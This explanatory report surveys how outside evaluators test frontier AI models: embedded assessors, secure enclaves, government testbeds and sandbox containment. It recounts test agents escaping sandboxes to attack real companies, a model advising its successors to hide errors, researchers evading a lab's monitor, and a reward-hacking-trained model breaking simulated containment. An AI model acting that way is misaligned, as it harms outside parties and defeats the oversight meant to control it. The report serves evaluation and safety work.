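The most common complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. She argues that talking to employees matters because they point out what outsiders have overlooked.

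OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes METR's view that outside researchers should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

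Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said that it was retreating from its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, and warns that the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to assessors. The rule that Apollo must tell OpenAI about unapproved contacts could discourage them further.

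OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said that assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list. This makes the list less rigid, but OpenAI still learns which staff each assessor wants to meet. The company has a legitimate reason for some of these controls, since an assessor who sees its code could take secrets to a rival. That risk would justify confidentiality agreements and secure devices more easily than limits on which staff a vetted assessor may speak to.

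At Anthropic, critics worry more about financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than an assessment fee if a report displeased Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled. The nonprofits avoid the financial conflict by refusing payment.

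Even with complete access, assessors would have too much material to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and contrasted them with the large resident teams that examine banks. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Its three researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

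### What a separate copy cannot show

An assessor inside the company can see how a behaviour arose. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester who receives only the finished model might see a hidden error but would not see when the behaviour began or what OpenAI was rewarding at the time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next. METR will have the monitoring records for the run it studies.

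Developers also use their models internally before release, often giving them access to company code and computers, so a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and what staff do after an alarm. Assessors can't examine these procedures with only a copy of the weights. METR and Redwood were able to find a way around OpenAI's monitor because they had access to the system OpenAI was using.

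Such records would be valuable to the university team with the deception probe. The team could run the probe on a series of checkpoints to see when in training the model began to lie. It could also replay internal work sessions in which staff had caught a model misreporting its actions, which would provide labelled lies that nobody had staged. An assessor with a copy of the finished model could check Apollo's second claim, and part of the fourth if it also had the raw reasoning, but would have little evidence on the other two.

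### What embedding gives up

The university team has no obvious way to get this access. NDIF gives out free keys, and anyone can download AuditBench, but OpenAI selected its four assessors and can reject individual members of the assessors' teams. The university team's best chance might be to persuade an assessor to run its probe. This is technically plausible because Transluce can bring some of its own tools and Goodfire works on model internals, but the assessors' agreements are for other tasks.

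Other researchers also cannot repeat the work, because the checkpoints, training records and staff conversations remain inside the company, and the published evidence may contain redactions. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion, a sceptic cannot search the same material with a better method. The company could give a second assessor the same access, but the four current assessors are answering different questions.

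Embedding assessors in companies also does not let anyone compare safety methods on a common model, because each assessor has its own task and access. METR's exercise in the spring used the same procedure at four companies, but each company supplied its own models.

Common reporting standards would help a little. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can at least compare how much freedom different assessors had. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors publicly confirm or refute specific safety claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. If assessors at several companies tested the same four claims, the public could compare the results across companies.

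## Sealed hardware and government platforms as neutral hosts

In the tests of closed models described so far, outsiders mostly worked through the developer's servers or in its offices, so the developer could see what they were doing, or at least decide whether to look. A neutral host would let a developer bring its model and an evaluator bring its tests without either having to show its part to the other. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, describes two kinds of host: an institution that both sides trust to keep their secrets, and a computer built so that even its operator cannot read the data it is processing.

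### Why both sides have something to hide

Developers fear that their models' weights will leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone published the full weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

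Evaluators fear that their tests will end up in the next round of training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tests could train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on them. Tests can also end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Promises such as OpenAI's zero-data retention help, but evaluators usually have to trust the developer to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

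### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave isolates a computation and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Some Intel and AMD server processors can work as enclaves, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a similar mode.

The isolation comes from encryption. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key. A cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

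The proof is called attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. As *Double Blind Evals* describes it, an outsider then takes these steps before sending any data:

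1. Send the enclave a random number and check that it appears in the signed report, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
2. Check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. Compare the hashes with those of the software the outsider expects.
4. Encrypt the data with a key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.

A matching hash shows which software is running, but not whether it is trustworthy. The source code should therefore be public, and everyone who compiles it should get the same file. If an operator swapped in a different version, anyone who rebuilt the software could expose the change. The chip's own firmware is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

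Two parties can use the same enclave to compute something from secrets that neither will share. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, announces whose is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation, then send their numbers. In an AI audit, the two secrets are the model and the test.

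These guarantees hold only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. They also don't cover everything an operator can observe from outside. Security researchers have worked out what users typed to a language model in an Intel enclave by watching which parts of memory the machine accessed. A developer that ran the enclave could in principle use such an attack to learn an evaluator's prompts.

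### The Pour Demain design

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for audits that look inside a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out the architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how it works and report on a trial. They work for Tinfoil, the company that hosted the trial, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

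An audit would go as follows:

1. **Agreeing on the computation.** The auditor prepares the test data and the code to run it. The developer prepares the weights and the software that serves the model.
2. **Checking and loading.** Both sides check the attestation, then send their material to the enclave in encrypted form. The weights never leave it.
3. **Measuring.** The auditor's code gets information about the model's internals through a standard interface, without seeing the weights. The auditor can record activations, change them to steer the model, or compute gradients for the input. In models that send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, the auditor can record which parts the model used.
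4. **Releasing the results.** A control at the exit, called the egress pipeline, restricts and records the data that leaves. The auditor receives only the results of the agreed computation.

This would suit the university team well, because it could train and run its probe much as it would on NDIF, but on a closed model.

Attestation would also make results easier to compare. If the signed report includes a hash of the weights, a second team can check that it is testing the same model as the first. McCann-Sayles and Verma say auditors would know they are testing "the correct weights". However, the report can only identify the weights in the enclave, so a developer could load a better-behaved version than the one it serves to customers, and the auditor would not know unless the live service offered a matching attestation.

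Developers may disagree about who should run the machines, so *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers three ways to divide control. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the measurement interface as still needing to be built and validated.

### How much could leak out

Like the download limit that Bau proposed for closed models, the egress pipeline is meant to bound the risk that someone extracts the model. The simplest bound comes from counting. If the host releases *N* results of *b* bits each, then the results can reveal at most

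*N* × *b* bits

about the weights, however cleverly the auditor has written the code.

Suppose the university team tests 100,000 transcripts and receives a one-byte score for each, or 100 kilobytes in total. A model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Even if the team's code secretly sent out pieces of the weights disguised as scores, the team would get less than one seven-millionth of the model.

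A host can be generous in releasing scores but should be very careful with raw activations, because the files can be much larger than the model itself. If each layer produces 6,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, and the team records six layers for 100,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens, the files would total 7.2 terabytes, nearly ten times the size of the model.

The bound has to cover all audits together, since a thief could collect a little each time. It also limits only the amount of information, not its value, and a few bytes are enough to reveal how many layers a model has. It doesn't cover information that leaks in other ways, such as through the time the model takes to answer.

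### What it costs in speed

Pour Demain tried the design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free interpretability library from UK AISI. Compared with the same hardware without the protection, the enclave slowed the model by 33.4% with the library attached and by 6.7% without it.

McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the difference to the extra messages that the enclave has to encrypt when the library is in use. A GPU receives its instructions from the main processor, and a model needs hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Serving software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The library's measuring code doesn't run during a replay, so the library has to turn replay off, and the processor and the GPU then exchange far more messages.

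A more detailed set of timings, apparently from another model, separates these effects.

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving, with the shortcut | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Shortcut off, no measurements | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Shortcut off, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages leave out most of the slowdown, which comes from recording activations. Recording took 3.5 times as long as normal serving without an enclave and almost five times as long with one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers the auditor wants to measure, but nobody did this in the trial. The university team might lose less time by using finished transcripts, because a model can process existing text in a few large steps instead of generating it one token at a time.

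The trial shows that an enclave can handle a very large model at a tolerable speed. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had to trust the enclave with a secret.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had already run an enclave pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, a government evaluator. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot.

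Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for one of its own models, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions as a stand-in for a confidential test. Each side also provided a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the actual model or questions. After both organisations had reviewed and approved the code, an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

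The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. The participants spent the rest writing the code together and agreeing to it. The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that the hardware would then enforce. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that they could, because each party got the information it needed and could refuse any step.

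The pilot did not test whether a company would entrust real weights to an enclave. It used one small model on modest hardware and did not hide the model's architecture, though a developer would normally insist on hiding it. Large models run on many GPUs, and the timing of messages between the GPUs might reveal something about the model. Approving a real audit would probably also take far longer than half an hour, because lawyers and security staff would examine much longer code.

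### Real secrets on both sides

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outside evaluators had tested one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with confidential questions. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

One evaluator, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights,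 and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report, explains the procedure but gives no scores for Gemini. Its slowdown figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA, not from measurements in the pilot.

The report also admits that the protection was incomplete. Developers and evaluators may want to hide some of their code as well as their data, but hidden code could copy the other side's secret and send it out. OpenMined lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which cannot send anything over a network. Google's software for Gemini contained proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all of the software.

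The evaluators also relied on Google to sign and verify the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that runs the computer, but here that company was also the developer the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. The enclave protected them better than a contract alone would have, yet they still had to trust Google at several points. Another company's cloud would have been more neutral, although Google would then have had to send its weights there.

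For the university team, the bigger problem is that AVERI could only send questions and read answers. The team needs access to a model's internals while its secrets stay protected. The Gemini pilot protected real secrets but gave no such access, and the GLM-5.1 trial gave access to a model that had no secret weights to protect.

Each pilot was also a private arrangement between particular organisations, in which one party started and paid for the enclave and the two shut it down afterwards. OpenMined credits the funder Coefficient Giving with years of support for the software, but nobody funds a permanent enclave that other teams can apply to use. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, so a permanent host could save a lot of work by letting developers approve a set of measurements once for many teams to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety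 Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

### The risks of each kind of access

A host must also decide what its users may do. Hurel and colleagues describe the risks in a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

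They rate a risk as high for a given kind of access if that access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes little. The table below gives their ratings for five of the risks, with a dash where they saw no relevant connection.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access continuing after it should end |
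|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System prompt and other settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
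| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model's internals the most dangerous. An attacker could use it to remove the model's safety training or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Unlike a jailbreak, which lasts for one conversation, such a change stays in the model and affects everyone who uses it afterwards.

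A separate test copy removes much of this danger. If the host deletes the copy after each experiment, a backdoor cannot reach customers. A researcher could still extract dangerous instructions, so the host would have to inspect the model's answers before releasing them, or return only scores.

The high theft rating for reading the internals covers both weights and activations, which Hurel and colleagues put in the same category. Someone who can read all the weights can copy the model, but a probe needs only activations, which never have to leave the enclave. The university team should therefore present less risk than the table suggests. The report recommends enclaves and environments without data export to protect against theft.

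The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from incidents that did not involve evaluators. A host can use the table to decide where to put its controls, but not to estimate how often an evaluator would misuse access.

### Two US government platforms

A testbed could rely on a government agency as the trusted institution instead of on sealed hardware. In 2026, two US agencies opened testing platforms that let outsiders compare models under common conditions.

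The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation in July. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes two ways for organisations to take part, both voluntary. They can supply a dataset and a task from their field to learn how well the leading models handle it, or submit a model to learn how it compares with its competitors on the same measures. NIST keeps the data hidden from the model developers so that they cannot train on it.

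NIST plans four phases, starting with a few partners and expanding from there. The first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST holds the test data, which solves the evaluator's half of the secrecy problem. But the platform measures how well models do useful work, and NIST has announced no way for a team to attach a filter or a probe to somebody else's model.

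The Mjölnir AI Testbed, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reverses this arrangement, with users bringing the models and the platform supplying the attacks. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced it in April. Users upload models that help to plan or run energy systems, then test whether an attacker could make them behave unsafely or reveal private data. They can also see how a model performs when something else has failed. The platform is meant for utilities, grid operators, suppliers, laboratories and other qualified organisations.

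Mjölnir comes closer to testing a safety method. A supplier could upload its model with and without a new defence, run the same attacks on both and see how much the defence helps. But the supplier would be testing its own model, built for the energy sector, and the university team has no closed chat model to upload.

Neither platform was built to test safety methods on frontier chat models. The US government tests such models itself through agreements with developers, but it does not run a laboratory for outside researchers. NIST has also begun working with OpenMined to run evaluations using the software from the Gemini pilot, and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards. This gives NIST experience with both kinds of neutral host, though the plan doesn't mention a facility that outside teams could use.

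## Test environments that reached real systems

A neutral host can keep a developer's weights and an evaluator's questions secret, but neither that secrecy nor keeping the test copy away from customers limits what a model does with its tools. A model that only returns text, like those on NDIF, cannot act on an outside system by itself, but an agent that can run programs and open network connections might break into a third party's server.

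In 2026, agents in at least five sets of tests acted on real systems outside the test. All five measured hacking skills, and the testers had removed some of the models' usual safeguards.

| Models | Who ran the environment | Boundary the operator intended | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No internet access, and no contact between agents on different tasks | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud platform Modal, a user of another service |
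| Three Claude models | Irregular, a contractor | No internet access | Three organisations, and the owners of other systems that ran a harmful software package |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | No internet access | The owner of a website |
| Meta models | Irregular | No internet access | One or more outside organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Internet access allowed, but attacks only on a simulated network | Providers of online services, with no harm found |

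### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The attack did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, so the separation between the test and the live service held, but that separation did not protect Hugging Face.

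OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved.

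### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, hosted the environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

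In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It carried on after concluding that the target was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

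Anthropic had run these tests on infrastructure with no access to its customers' data. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had broken into a real website in much the same way. The website's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the fault that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

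A shared host is supposed to give every model the same conditions. At Irregular, the models of three developers shared the same fault.

### The tests at UK AISI

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute found 19 events that went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

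The tests began on 25 July, and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. It found that Mythos 5 had not escaped its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and that no real-world harm had resulted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. This matters for any shared testbed, because a model that can find what another has left behind is not taking the same test.

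### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed fairly soon. External tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

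- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection leads to the model's API, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Partners check this setup before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Partners confirm that each task has a solution.
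- The prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It phrases the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

An evaluator who needs internet access for an unreleased model has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

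OpenAI's figures support the condition about solvable tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that cannot finish a task legitimately tend to look for other ways. The condition also makes the most capable models harder to test, because testing them requires tasks that no model has solved yet, and someone must now prove that each of those tasks can be solved.

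The wording of the prompt probably mattered too. Mythos 5 at first identified publishing its package on the real internet as an unacceptable attack, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, as the prompt had implied. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies even if the network turns out to be open.

OpenAI has published more about its own research than about outside tests. After the attack, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each run before letting it restart. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires all evaluations with tools to have monitors that read the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

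In August, OpenAI announced a review of its work with outside evaluators. The review was to cover how the company identifies risky tests, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a run. OpenAI's May playbook had focused on getting valid results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published seven principles for outside assessors in September. One gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, but it does nothing to contain a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff use the model.

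Irregular went further than either company asked. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

### Isolation against realism

These measures make tests safer but less like deployment. Customers' agents search the web, install software and log in to services. If a test removes all of this, an agent may fail because it lacks a tool it would have in deployment, or may never meet the situation where it would misbehave. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* argues that a meaningful test of hacking needs realistic systems and enough freedom for the model to behave unexpectedly. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

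A testbed has three main options.

| Option | What it can show | What it cannot show | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Skill with the files and programs supplied; how two safety methods compare on repeatable runs | How an agent finds tools, uses online services or reacts to strangers' content | A flaw in the isolation |
| Simulated services | What an agent attempts when it seems to have websites, accounts and other people's systems within reach | Whether the attempt would work on a real system; how the agent behaves when it believes the stakes are real | A flaw in the isolation, if the agent can also run real code |
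| Monitored live access | Behaviour in conditions close to deployment, including surprises that no tester planned | The same run twice, because the internet changes | Harm to outsiders before anyone steps in |

Blocking network access is the safest choice only if the isolation works. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes help but that building a secure one for something much smarter than its builders is hard. The Irregular cases were simpler. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access is a basic control.

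Simulated services allow experiments that would be reckless on a live network. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model inventing the result of every tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked the simulated systems of other companies. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not go nearly as far.

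This is good evidence that the training made the model worse, because both versions faced the same scenarios. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, and Anthropic cites the July incidents as a sign that its models are not perfectly aligned. Mythos 5 shows why simulated results can be hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a simulated company may be willing to do harm, or it may have guessed that the company does not exist. The result also depends on how well the simulated tools imitate real ones.

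When a test can reach real systems, limiting the damage depends on noticing the problem quickly. UK AISI's monitoring detected the problem after the tests had been running for three days, and containing the activity then took about an hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal tests avoids delays in detection and response by blocking a suspicious action before it runs.

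Removing safeguards makes a test less realistic as well as more dangerous. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. Evaluators have a reason to leave out the harness and prompt when they want to know the most a model can do, but a team testing a new safety method usually doesn't, because the method would work alongside both in the served system.

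The university team could therefore do most of its work offline, because most of the lies it needs require no outside connection. The team could use simulated services to catch an agent misreporting its work, since the lie shows in the transcript whether or not the tool is real. A developer could also supply transcripts of real sessions. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer this way on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testing on recordings harms nobody, but it cannot show what the agent would have done after the reviewer stopped it.

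### Who is responsible

In the Anthropic tests, Irregular ran the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic supplied a model without the usual filters. In its prompt, Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. According to Anthropic, neither company checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the runs closely enough to notice the problem. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

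Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This describes how the company investigates incidents and does not mean it accepts legal liability. Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a sandbox.

The host is naturally responsible for ensuring that the network is closed. But the developer decides to remove the safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked what its models did, and knows more than the host about how persistent the model is. So it seems reasonable to expect the developer to check the host's environment before handing over a model without them. Anthropic's conditions move in this direction, but they are one company's terms and leave most of the checking to the partner.

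The Next Web points out that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. Stricter terms from developers may prevent another incident, but they also give a company one more justification for refusing a test it dislikes.

The duty to warn outsiders is also unclear. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI's review was meant to produce clearer procedures for such notices.

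Courts may settle part of the question. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But OpenAI ran that test environment itself, so a ruling on the attack might do little to settle how a developer and a contractor should share the blame.

Many of the new conditions would be expensive for a university, especially live monitoring and a sandbox that can withstand a capable hacking agent. A permanent shared testbed could pay for them once on behalf of many teams. Its operator would also have to accept responsibility for every model it hosts and agree with each developer on who pays if a model escapes the sandbox.

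## How a test copy can differ from the live service

A safety method that works on an isolated copy may work less well on the live service. The copy may be a different version of the model or run on different servers, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Even with an exact copy, testers may never try the kind of task on which the model fails.

### A different version under the same name

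In April 2025, the version of Meta's new open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick that the company entered in LMArena was different from the one that anyone could download. LMArena is a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. Willison also quotes LMArena's later statement that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

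LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The customised version of Meta's Maverick model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

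Meta did not clearly break a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry's full name included "Experimental". But Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) suggests that some of LMArena's wider problems arose gradually, as its organisers made concessions to certain large providers. The host of a shared testbed could face pressure to make similar concessions if it depends on a few companies for its models.

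A testbed needs a better identifier than the model's name, such as a hash of the weights, which the developer would also have to publish for the live service. Even a change of style could affect a probe's results, because a threshold that suits short, plain answers may raise more false alarms on long ones full of emoticons.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

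| Fault | Start | What happened | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
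| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug, and the step that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong ones | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Testers would have seen different results depending on where they connected. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect either platform. Routing was also "sticky", meaning a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so one tester might have seen many bad answers while another saw none.

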